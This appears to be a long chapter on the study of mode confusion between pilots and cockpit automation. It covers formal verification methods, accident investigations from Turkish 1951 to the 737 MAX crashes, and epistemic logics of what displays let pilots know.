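Degani, who had earlier studied checklists with Wiener, and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel asked whether a pilot who knows the manual and watches the display can always predict what matters for the task. They used extensive simulator sessions, supported by the manufacturer, to work out how a modern airliner's autopilot behaves, and then tested it in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000).

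Suppose this aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet and begins altitude capture at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, a controller tells the crew to descend. If the pilot sets 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there, because 8,000 is above the altitude where capture began. If the pilot instead sets 6,000 feet, which is below that altitude, the aircraft keeps climbing without any limit.

An airline crew had reported the second outcome to NASA. They were at 26,500 feet, climbing to 27,000, when a controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude during capture, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. At that rate, the unwanted climb lasted more than six minutes.

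Degani and Heymann's test has four steps:

1. Write the machine's actual behavior as a state machine.
2. Define the task. Here the pilot must always be able to tell whether the aircraft will eventually level off at the selected altitude.
3. Write the user model, which in this case came from the manufacturer's training manuals, and record which of the machine's events look the same to the user.
4. Run the two machines together. The user model is wrong if the machine can make a transition that the model lacks. The model is too coarse if one event, as the user sees it, can lead to outcomes that differ for the task.

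The autopilot failed the last step because, from altitude capture, changing the selected altitude could lead either to a level-off or to an unlimited climb, and a pilot could not use the user model to predict which. According to the manual, any setting the aircraft had already passed would cancel the capture, so the pilot in the example would wrongly expect 8,000 feet to have the same effect as 6,000.

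Correcting the manual would not have solved the problem, because to use the correct rule the pilot has to know the altitude at which capture began. That altitude varies with the rate of climb, and the display never showed it as a separate value. The pilot would have had to notice the mode change and read the moving altitude scale at the same instant. Degani and Heymann therefore argued that training alone could not remove the ambiguity and that the manufacturer had to change the display or the autopilot.

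Their argument is strong for this task, but a pilot using a display that fails the test will not necessarily make an error. The test requires the pilot to predict the result before changing the setting. In practice, a pilot can change the setting and then watch whether the aircraft starts down, a check that the crew near 27,000 feet apparently missed. Whether a display passes also depends on how the researchers define the task. The same display would pass if the pilot only had to name the current mode, because it correctly showed altitude capture and vertical speed.

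Degani and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from the task to the simplest adequate display. They started by merging all the states that looked equivalent for the task, then separated them only where the same button could have both an acceptable and an unacceptable result. In a toy example with three safe states and one dangerous one, a display that showed only "safe" or "dangerous" was not enough, because one button was harmless in the first safe state but led to danger from the second. Separating the first state from the other two safe ones solved the problem, so the user needed three labels instead of four. For the airliner, Degani and Heymann suggested displaying either the altitude where capture began or simply whether the aircraft would level off.

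### Bredereke and Lankenau's definition

Rushby had compared two machines directly, and Degani and Heymann had added the display and the task. Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau, computer scientists in Bremen, wanted a general definition of mode confusion that covered what the user perceives and what matters for safety. They based it on refinement, a relation software engineers use to check whether a detailed design satisfies a more abstract specification. A machine refines a specification if it never does anything the specification rules out and never refuses anything the specification guarantees.

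Bredereke and Lankenau treated the user's mental model as the specification for the machine. They defined mode confusion as a case where the machine's safety-relevant behavior, as the user perceives it, does not refine the safety-relevant part of that model, meaning that the machine can behave in a way the model does not allow.

Under this definition, a pilot can be vague without being confused. A pilot who expects the MD-88 to start leveling off "somewhere below 5,000 feet" is right whether it starts at 4,100 or 4,500. A pilot who believes that changing the rate of climb can never cancel the level-off is confused, because the autopilot can do something this belief rules out. The second half of the definition covers the 737-300 pilots who expected the wrong buttons to get them out of approach mode.

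Bredereke and Lankenau also classified confusions by cause. A user can perceive the machine incorrectly or have false knowledge about it. A user can also have the right knowledge but fail to use the relevant part while concentrating on a task, like the pilots who could explain the 737's autothrottle but forgot to disconnect it. The distinction is useful because a clearer display can correct a false perception but won't help much if the pilot misunderstands what it shows.

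To apply the definition, researchers must still decide what is relevant to safety and what the user believes. If they get either wrong, a computer can check the refinement correctly but give a misleading answer.

### Where the pilot's model comes from

Researchers can write down an autopilot's rules from its specification, but they have no equivalent document for a pilot. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) considered models of human behavior much harder to build than models of machines, because so many psychological and social factors are hard to describe formally.

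Interviews and simulator sessions can show what individual pilots believe, but *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) suggests that a generic model is more useful for judging a design. Such a model can come from training materials or from a simple expectation, such as that pressing a button twice should undo its effect. A model from a manual represents what pilots are supposed to know, which may be more than they remember. The case against a design is therefore strong if it surprises even a pilot who knows the whole manual, as the autopilot Degani and Heymann studied did, but a design that produces no such surprises may still confuse real pilots.

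Denis Javaux offered a way to predict the difference. He argued, partly in work with Peter Polson, that pilots unconsciously simplify what they have learned and lose the parts they rarely use. For example, a pilot may learn that changing the rate of climb leaves the capture in place unless the autopilot has already begun to level off. The exception matters for only a few seconds of each climb. The pilot may change the rate hundreds of times outside those seconds, see the aircraft level off every time, and end up with a rule that has no exception. Rushby attributed this shortened rule to the MD-88 pilot.

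Javaux's account may also explain why so many 737 pilots forgot the autothrottle at 40 knots. Rushby proposed combining the two methods by taking the model from the manual, removing the rarely used conditions, and searching again. The simplified model is still a prediction, and researchers would need to test it on pilots before concluding that they think that way.

Rushby acknowledged that, even with a good model of a pilot's beliefs, the method could not find problems caused by overloaded attention or by difficulty in recalling the right mental model. The method also did not represent time, so the search treated the captain's turn of the wheel the same way whether it came a tenth of a second or five seconds after the mode changed. A better display could have helped only in the five-second case.

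### The number of states and the use in industry

Rushby's models had between 7 and 14 states. Real systems have far more, because every independent yes-or-no item doubles the number of combinations, so forty items give about a trillion. Model checkers in the late 1990s routinely handled tens of millions of states, and some could handle many more by representing large groups of states with a single formula.

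Quantities such as altitude and speed are harder to model than modes. Bolton and colleagues reported that methods for combining the two could handle about half a dozen such quantities at most. Rushby avoided the problem by replacing altitude with two events, nearing the target altitude and reaching it. This simplification was harmless in the MD-88 case, but it would have hidden the fault that Degani and Heymann found, which depends on whether the new altitude setting is above or below the altitude where capture began.

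*Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) describes one of the more realistic trials. Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, and two University of Minnesota researchers analyzed the mode logic of a representative flight guidance system. They searched for features from Leveson's list instead of comparing the system with a model of the pilot. They used a model checker and a theorem prover, a program that helps an expert prove a property step by step.

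They first tried to list every way the system could enter roll mode, a default mode that pilots never selected directly. People who knew the specification well came up with 19. The tools found exceptions to some of these and two more ways. None of them was surprising in retrospect, but nobody had listed all 21 without the tools.

The tools also found a hidden mode, a condition the pilot cannot see that changes how the system responds. Switching off one pilot's flight director could clear the mode labels or leave them on, depending partly on whether the other pilot's flight director was on. Only the other pilot's display showed whether it was on. Joshi and colleagues thought this case was probably unimportant.

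They then proved that whenever two states differed in their modes, the displays differed too. But the proof covered only the modes on the researchers' list, which did not include the other pilot's flight director. A different label also helps only if the pilot notices and understands it, as the 747 experiment with VNAV ALT had shown.

There is less evidence that manufacturers adopted these methods as a regular part of cockpit design. The studies were mostly demonstrations on simplified or representative systems, and outside researchers often lacked the real specifications. Joshi and colleagues still described finding and reducing the sources of mode confusion as partly an art. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a master's thesis from the MD-11 project, Rodriguez (2000) reported that human experts found most of the significant errors in formal specifications of complex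 systems. The thesis therefore used a notation that pilots and engineers could read with little training.

Others wanted to prevent the mismatch. Sanjay Vakil proposed that designers write a model of the automation for its operators early on, then base both the software and the training on it. Rodriguez and colleagues recommended a similar order. This approach would make it harder for the manual and the autopilot to follow different rules, though pilots could still forget the model.

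Later researchers mostly combined model checking with other methods. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) paired it with a simulation of the pilot and the aircraft, which can represent time and continuous motion. Leveson's group adapted a broader hazard analysis to mode confusion in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023). The analysis examines how people, software and organizations interact, including factors that a table of modes and buttons leaves out.

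## Accidents with thrust modes and flight-control software, 2009 to 2019

Rushby's model of an autopilot could not represent a sensor that falsely registered an event. In February 2009, a false reading of this kind put a Boeing 737's autothrottle into its landing mode at 2,000 feet.

### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

The aircraft was approaching Amsterdam from Istanbul with 135 people on board. The first officer, a former air force pilot new to airline flying, was the pilot flying. The captain was instructing, and a third pilot watched from the observer's seat. Most of this account comes from the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

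The 737 had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal reflected from the ground. The left one read −8 feet but did not flag the value as faulty, so the autothrottle kept using it. The right one read correctly and supplied height data to the right-hand autopilot, which was flying the aircraft.

Just before a normal touchdown, the autothrottle goes into a mode called retard flare, which closes the throttles. It does so when four conditions hold:

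1. The radio height is below 27 feet.
2. The flaps are extended more than 12.5 degrees.
3. The autothrottle is controlling speed.
4. The aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to capture one.

The false reading satisfied the first condition, and the crew satisfied the second by setting flaps 15. Altitude hold still blocked the mode. Controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it was above the glideslope, so the crew had to select vertical speed mode to descend to it. This ended altitude hold, and the throttles went to idle. The annunciator showed RETARD instead of MCP SPD, the label for holding the speed set on the mode control panel.

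| Time | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | The crew starts the descent and the throttles go to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft meets the glideslope |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew selects flaps 40 |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | The speed falls through the selected value |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | The stick shaker warns of a stall |
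| 10:25:56 | about 350 | not given | A pilot pushes the thrust levers fully forward |
| 10:26:02 | 0 | not given | The aircraft hits a field |

For the first minute, the crew wanted idle thrust because they had to descend and slow down at the same time. The autothrottle should have added power once the speed reached 144 knots, but in retard flare mode it no longer held any speed. The autopilot raised the nose to stay on the glideslope, which slowed the aircraft further. The crash killed nine people, including all three pilots.

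The Dutch Safety Board had commissioned a separate study from Sidney Dekker, a critic of the concept of situation awareness. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) explained that the label RETARD stood for two modes. A pilot who read the label correctly still could not tell which mode was active. One mode idled the engines for a descent and then let the pilots set thrust by hand, with protection against low speed. The other, retard flare, had no such protection and pulled the thrust levers back if a pilot pushed them forward and let go.

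The crew knew that the left altimeter was wrong. It had set off several false landing gear warnings, and the captain and the observer had both mentioned it. According to the pilots' manuals, the right flight control computer used the right altimeter, so the crew could reasonably think that the fault would not affect an approach on the right autopilot. Their manuals and training did not explain that the autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter. Dekker wrote that it always used the left one. The Dutch Safety Board found that it would have switched to the right if the left had flagged a fault, but the left had not flagged one.

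This gap explains why the crew had no reason to distrust the autothrottle, but not why three pilots missed the falling airspeed for 24 seconds. Dekker argued that they had to notice something that failed to happen, since the throttles stayed where they were, and that people are poor at this. But there were also visible signs, as the nose rose well above its usual position and a box around the airspeed turned amber and flashed for the last nine seconds before the stick shaker activated. The pilots were going through the landing checklist at the time, and the observer was telling the cabin crew to prepare for landing. The airline's rules required the pilots to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet if they had not finished that checklist.

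When the stick shaker started, someone, probably the first officer, pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain took over, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle, but the levers stayed at idle for several more seconds. In simulator tests, applying full thrust immediately saved the aircraft. Once the actual aircraft had stalled, it would have needed 500 to 800 feet to recover, and it had no more than 450.

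Boeing had reviewed two similar events in 2004, in which the throttles had closed at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and concluded that pilots would have enough warning to intervene. The Dutch Safety Board learned of six other cases, two of them on the same aircraft in the two days before the crash, and all six crews landed safely, which gives Boeing's conclusion some support. In at least four of the six, however, the aircraft was already established on the glideslope, where idle thrust would have looked wrong at once, whereas on Flight 1951 it looked right for more than a minute.

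Boeing also had poor information about how common the fault was. The accident aircraft's data showed 148 false radio heights in 1,143 flights, about one for every eight flights, but pilots had reported few of them.

### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. Unlike the 737's autothrottle, the A330's computers detected that the readings disagreed. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law.

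A control law is the set of rules an Airbus's computers use to turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces, so it is a kind of mode. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back cannot stall the aircraft. Alternate law doesn't have this limit, so the same pull can stall the aircraft.

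The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The false airspeed readings lasted about a minute at most. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The display showed the change of control law, and the pilot monitoring read it aloud. Its effect on the stall protection was harder to grasp. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no message made this explicit. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) recounts French investigators' finding that the series of failure messages did not help the crew identify the problem or the right procedure. Logicians later reconstructed what the pilots could have known from their instruments.

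In its BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), France's accident investigation bureau found the first nose-up input fairly easy to understand as a startled reaction, but not the pilot's persistence. It offered several possible explanations:

- The pilot was concentrating on keeping the wings level, on the airspeed or on the failure messages.
- The pilot had wanted to climb before the autopilot disconnected, and began to do so more or less consciously.
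- The aircraft was at the edge of a cloud layer, and clear sky above was attractive.
- Trying to understand the situation left too little attention for flying.
- Turbulence hid the effect of the inputs.

The flight director may also have contributed. Its bars disappeared and returned several times, and sometimes indicated a climb. The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447* presented a "broken" flight director as the reason the pilot kept pulling back on the stick. The BEA suggested only that the bars might have confirmed the crew's mistaken view, because the recorders don't show whether the pilot was following them.

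The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Investigators thought the pilots might not have recognized it, might have dismissed it after brief earlier warnings, or might have taken the aircraft's shaking for a sign of excessive speed. Their displays did not show the angle of attack, which would have told them that the aircraft was stalled. AVweb also reported that the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

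The warning then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid, because the sensor vanes need enough airflow to be reliable. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings could become valid again and the warning returned. A pilot judging by the warning alone would have concluded that lowering the nose was wrong. The aircraft had already been stalled for some time, so this can't explain how the stall began, but it may have made recovery less likely. According to Flying, the BEA recommended a review of how the warning worked at very low speeds.

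### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather with no sensor failures. The pilot flying was still training on the 777. The instructor beside him had 3,200 hours on it but had only recently qualified to teach on it, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*.

The aircraft was too high. The crew had already set the go-around altitude of 3,000 feet on the mode control panel. The pilot flying called for more flap, but the instructor delayed because the aircraft was too fast. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the pilot flying then selected flight level change without announcing it.

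Since the selected altitude was above the aircraft, it began to climb. The pilot flying switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This changed the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control airspeed. In flight level change, the autopilot normally controls airspeed, but with the autopilot off, the pilots had to control it themselves.

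HOLD appeared on the annunciator, but neither pilot nor the observer noted the change, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The NTSB's early figures from the flight recorder show how the speed fell:

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 82, when the autopilot disconnected | 1,600 | not given |
| 73 | 1,400 | 170 |
| 54 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 34 | 500 | 134 |
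| 16 | 200 | 118 |
| 8, as the thrust levers moved forward | 125 | 112 |
| 3 | not given | 103 |

Asiana's aircraft slowed to the correct approach speed of 137 knots at about 500 feet, where the pilots had to decide whether the approach was stable. It was also close to the right path at that moment. The Flight Safety Foundation called these indications deceptive because the speed was still falling quickly. The thrust levers were at idle and the descent was too steep, so the crew had grounds to abandon the landing. As at Amsterdam, idle thrust was appropriate until the aircraft slowed to its target speed, but the thrust then stayed at idle.

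The pilots noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not begin a go-around until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall, and three of the 307 people on board died.

The pilot flying had expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed. Experience gave him some reason to, because the 777's autothrottle can turn itself on if the aircraft gets too slow, but that function did not work in HOLD. The NTSB estimated that it would otherwise have added power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the crash. This was a clear case of mode confusion in which the pilot's own actions had changed the mode. The NTSB (2014) recommended better 777 training and documentation on autothrottle modes and the logic of automatic activation.

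### Emirates Flight 521

On August 3, 2016, another 777 crew expected thrust that the engines did not deliver. Their Emirates flight floated along the runway at Dubai and touched down late. An automated voice warned of a long landing, and the crew decided to go around.

In a normal go-around, the pilot presses a switch on the thrust levers, and the autothrottle moves the levers forward. But once a 777's wheels have touched the runway, the switch has no effect and the pilot has to push the levers by hand, as FlightGlobal explained. The aircraft lifted off again four seconds after the warning. Four seconds later the flaps began to retract to the go-around setting, and two seconds after that a pilot selected the landing gear up, with the engines still at idle. The aircraft reached about 85 feet and sank back onto the runway. All 300 people on board escaped, but a firefighter died.

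According to a summary of the *Final Report B773 Dubai UAE Runway Impact Attempted GA, 3 Aug 2016* (2020) by the GCAA, the UAE's civil aviation authority, neither pilot noticed that the autothrottle had not responded to the switch. They could have seen this from the engine gauges, the motionless levers and the thrust mode, which would not have changed to go-around. AeroInside's *Emirates B773 at Dubai on Aug 3rd 2016* (2020) quotes the finding that thrust stayed at idle until the last three seconds and that the crew did not effectively monitor their instruments.

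The crew were also unfamiliar with going around after touchdown. Pilots practice go-arounds mostly from the air, where the go-around switch always works, so they may never learn that it works only when the wheels are off the ground. This resembles the shortened rules that Javaux described. The next step in a go-around is to raise the gear once the aircraft is climbing, and this aircraft did climb for a few seconds on the speed left over from the landing. Checking the thrust would have interrupted that sequence. The AP also reported that controllers had not told the crew that wind shear had prevented two earlier flights from landing, but the crew needed thrust regardless of the wind.

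### Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Unlike the Asiana and Emirates pilots, who misunderstood functions they used regularly, Boeing 737 MAX pilots had to deal with a function most of them had never heard of. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer to bring the nose down.

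According to the NTSB, the original version of MCAS became active only in manual flight with the flaps up, when an angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again five seconds after they released the switches. If one sensor kept giving a falsely high reading, this cycle could continue until the pilots cut off power to the trim motor with two other switches.

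On October 28, 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. After several MCAS movements, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and turned it off again. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. Afterwards the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but the maintenance log had no entry for the continuous stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches.

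The next crew therefore lacked the most useful information about their aircraft. On October 29 they countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes without using the cutout switches. They did not fully counter its last few movements, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Throughout the flight, the captain's stick shaker warned of a stall, and alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed. A message that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed should also have appeared. Boeing had intended this message to be standard, but the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarizes the nine contributing factors identified by Indonesian investigators, which include this fault and the absence of MCAS from manuals and training. The investigators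 saw the message as useful mainly to mechanics, who might have used it to find the bad sensor after the previous flight. It would not have warned pilots that the stabilizer was about to move.

Pilots had more information by the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on March 10, 2019. In November 2018, the FAA had ordered a flight manual revision that described the symptoms and told crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On Flight 302, the left sensor suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right. After two MCAS movements, the pilots discussed the switches and apparently used them.

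But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control columns to stay level. According to the Ethiopian preliminary report, the first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. High speed makes the hand wheel much harder to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, somebody used the electric trim twice, which means the power was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board. This crew knew at least part of what the Lion Air crew had not known, so missing information can't fully explain the second crash.

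### What Boeing assumed that pilots would do

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classified this as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognize the stabilizer's movement, counter it immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

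To test how pilots would respond, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a simulator at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude alerts. The Daily Herald reported that Flight 302 also had a voice warning, "Don't sink", and quoted Dana Schulze of the NTSB as saying that nobody had evaluated the actual scenario in the simulator.

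The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the crew that landed safely. Three flights are a small sample, and two involved the same aircraft. Still, if 90 percent of crews would have responded immediately, the chance that none of three independent crews would do so is one in a thousand. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. It asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots and to require manufacturers to account for the effects of simultaneous alerts.

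### False data, missing information and mode confusion

News coverage often treated these accidents as examples of pilots confused by automation, but the crews were missing different things.

| Accident | False sensor data | What the crew probably expected | What manuals, training or displays left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish 1951 | Left radio altimeter | The autothrottle would hold 144 knots | Which altimeter the autothrottle used, and which RETARD mode was active |
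| Air France 447 | Airspeed, briefly | Unknown; perhaps that the aircraft could not stall | A clear message about the airspeeds, and the angle of attack |
| Asiana 214 | None | The autothrottle would hold the approach speed | A clear account of when automatic activation did not work |
| Emirates 521 | None | The switch would add thrust | Enough practice in going around after touchdown |
| Lion Air 610 | Left angle-of-attack sensor | Trimming would solve the problem | The existence of MCAS, and the sensor disagreement alert |
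| Ethiopian 302 | Left angle-of-attack sensor | Unknown | How to recover when the hand wheel would not turn |

The Asiana and Emirates crews experienced mode confusion even though their systems had correct data and worked as designed, so better sensors would not have helped them. On the Turkish flight, a false altimeter reading caused the mode change, and an ambiguous label and an incomplete manual then made the change hard to recognize. Either a comparison of the two altimeters or a different label might have prevented the accident.

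The Lion Air case fits the term "mode confusion" less well. It meets Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, because the aircraft could do something that the pilots' mental model did not allow. But that definition covers both pilots who misunderstood what they were taught and pilots who were never taught it. More training on existing manuals could have helped only the pilots who misunderstood.

### Crews, training or design

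The official findings on Flight 1951 emphasized the pilots' failure to monitor their speed and recover from the stall, although the Dutch Safety Board also criticized Boeing for not warning airlines. Dekker gave more weight to the aircraft's design. He argued that few other airlines could consider themselves safe from such an accident, since it had happened to a captain with almost 11,000 hours on the 737 at an airline with normal training standards. He also objected that Boeing's advice after the crash, to watch the instruments more carefully, left the system vulnerable to a single faulty sensor.

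In January 2020 a New York Times investigation (reprinted in the NZ Herald) reported that the Dutch Safety Board had softened or removed criticism of Boeing after comments from an American team that included Boeing, the NTSB and the FAA. The team had argued that the aircraft was "easily recoverable" and that Boeing had given crews appropriate guidance. The board had also kept Dekker's study confidential. It published the study the day after the investigation appeared, according to The New York Times' *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*.

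David Woods, who had studied automation surprises with Sarter, told the newspaper that everybody should have taken the Turkish crash as a warning. He saw the same pattern in the MAX accidents: one faulty sensor, information missing from the manuals, and an assumption that pilots would cope. Boeing replied that the accidents involved fundamentally different inputs and phases of flight. Joe Sedor of the NTSB, who led the American team in the Dutch investigation, agreed that reliance on a single sensor had contributed to the Turkish and MAX accidents but warned against reducing complex accidents to that one factor.

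Those differences are real, but they don't refute Woods's point about how Boeing judged the risk. In both cases Boeing relied on pilots as the protection against a single failure. The American team was probably right that a prompt response would have saved Flight 1951, and six other crews had shown that pilots could catch the fault. But the fault appeared often, so crews had many chances to miss it. Boeing already had software that compared the two altimeters and had installed it on new aircraft from 2006, but it did not work with the accident aircraft's older type of autothrottle. After the crash, Boeing developed a compatible version, which the FAA made mandatory.

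The NTSB divided responsibility differently for Asiana 214. Its probable cause included the crew's mismanagement of the approach, their poor monitoring of airspeed, and the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control. It listed the automation's complexity, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, as contributing factors. Acting chairman Christopher Hart said that the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand, as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). His description is fair, but the pilots could hardly have known which part of their understanding was wrong. Sarter and Woods had found the same difficulty with the 737's autothrottle 20 years earlier.

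Investigators also disagreed about Ethiopian 302. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had caused the nose-down movements but objected that the report had not adequately examined the crew's performance. For example, the pilots had left the engines at takeoff thrust, and the resulting speed made the stabilizer harder to move by hand. This criticism is compatible with the NTSB's own 2019 findings. If the stick shaker and other alerts distracted the pilots from managing thrust, their error was also evidence against the assumption behind Boeing's design.

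## Logics of what an instrument lets a pilot know, 2013 to 2018

The pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 could not tell from the label RETARD which of two autothrottle modes was active. Researchers can use epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, to state this kind of gap exactly and prove that it exists. Philosophers developed it, and computer scientists later used it to work out what information each machine in a network can have about the others. From 2013, a few researchers applied it to pilots and other human operators.

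### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Imagine a list of all the states an aircraft could be in. In some of them the pilot would observe exactly the same things, so the pilot cannot tell them apart. Logicians call these the pilot's possible worlds, and the pilot knows a fact if it is true in all of them. They write K(p) for "the pilot knows that p":

K(p) holds in a state if p is true in every state that the pilot cannot tell apart from it.

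Suppose an altimeter is accurate to within 50 feet and reads 2,000 feet. The true altitude could be anything from 1,950 to 2,050 feet. The pilot knows the aircraft is above 1,900 feet, because that is true across the whole range, but does not know it is above 2,000 feet, even if it is actually at 2,030.

Under this definition nobody can know something false, because the actual state is always one of the possible worlds. That fits the everyday meaning of "know", but it means K alone cannot describe a pilot who is sure of the wrong mode.

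The definition also implies that people know more than they do. If some facts are true in every possible world, so is everything that follows from them, and the pilot counts as knowing all of it. Logicians call this logical omniscience. A logically omniscient chess player would know after the first move how the game would end. Real pilots fall well short of this. For example, some of the 737 pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator did not apply what they knew about the autothrottle.

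### Displays, automatic conclusions and one round of deduction

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, described a more realistic operator, who reaches conclusions in three steps:

1. The operator takes in what the displays show. This is explicit knowledge.
2. The operator draws conclusions that take almost no effort, such as seeing which of two numbers is larger. This is automatic knowledge.
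3. The operator applies a fixed list of if-then rules, which make up the operator's mental model. A rule can use explicit and automatic knowledge but not the result of another rule, so there is only one round of deduction.

They called the result bounded knowledge. Unlike K, it can be false, because a display may be faulty or a rule may be wrong.

In one example, a pilot on final approach has two indicators, one for the flaps and one for the landing gear. The flaps are not fully extended and the gear is up.

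| Step | What the pilot now has |
|---|---|
| Explicit knowledge | The flaps are not fully extended, and the gear is up |
| Automatic knowledge | The aircraft is not configured for landing |
| One round of deduction | The aircraft is on final approach and not configured for it, so go around |

The rule in the last step, that the flaps should be fully extended and the gear down and locked on final approach, comes from training. The pilot also needs to know that the aircraft is on final approach, which neither indicator shows. Moses and Shamo assumed this knowledge because the moment they chose to model occurs during final approach.

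The pilot can reach "go around" within the one round allowed only because "not configured for landing" was automatic. If the pilot needed a rule to work that out, the round would be over before the decision to go around. The result therefore depends on which conclusions the researcher counts as automatic, and the logic doesn't determine that choice. Counting this one as automatic is probably right for a rested crew on a normal approach, but the crew at Karachi in 2020 landed the aircraft on its engines despite having a gear indicator and several alarms.

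Moses and Shamo then proposed two tests of an operator's knowledge. It is sound if everything the operator takes as known is true, which requires accurate displays and valid rules. If a dirty switch lights a green lamp for an unlocked landing gear leg, the pilot's knowledge is unsound because the display is wrong. Knowledge is adequate if it is sound and the operator also knows that something is wrong whenever the system is in an unacceptable state. What counts as unacceptable depends on the system. In the example above, they considered the approach acceptable as long as the crew could still go around.

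Their main theorem is that if the system is sound, anything the pilot knows in the bounded sense is also known in the sense of K, meaning that it is true in all of the pilot's possible worlds. This follows because the pilot's conclusions depend only on what the pilot observes, so they are the same in all states that look the same. Soundness means that those conclusions are true in every one of these states, which is the definition of K.

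Their Corollary 2 gives the reverse form, which is more useful to a designer. If even a perfect reasoner could not know something from the available information, no set of true rules will let a real pilot know it.

### A gear indicator with only two readings

Landing gear has three states. Moses and Shamo imagined a designer who assumes it has only two, up and down, and tries to save money by installing a single indicator that reads "up" or "not up".

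| Landing gear | Indicator | Acceptable at touchdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | No |
| Moving between up and down | Not up | No |
| Down and locked | Not up | Yes |

A pilot who sees "not up" cannot tell moving gear from locked gear. They explained the fault informally, but it also follows from Corollary 2:

1. Suppose the aircraft is about to touch down while its gear is still moving. Something is wrong.
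2. The indicator reads "not up", as it would if the gear were locked down. In that case nothing would be wrong.
3. "Something is wrong" is therefore false in one of the pilot's possible worlds, so the pilot does not know it.
4. By Corollary 2, no sound set of rules can give the pilot this knowledge.
5. Adequacy requires the pilot to have it. No set of rules is therefore both sound and adequate for this display.

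Training can change only the rules pilots apply to a reading, so it cannot fix a display that reads "not up" both when the gear is moving and when it is locked down. If pilots were taught that "not up" meant safe, they would sometimes land on unlocked gear, and the opposite rule would keep them from ever landing. The designer has to add a reading that distinguishes moving gear from locked gear.

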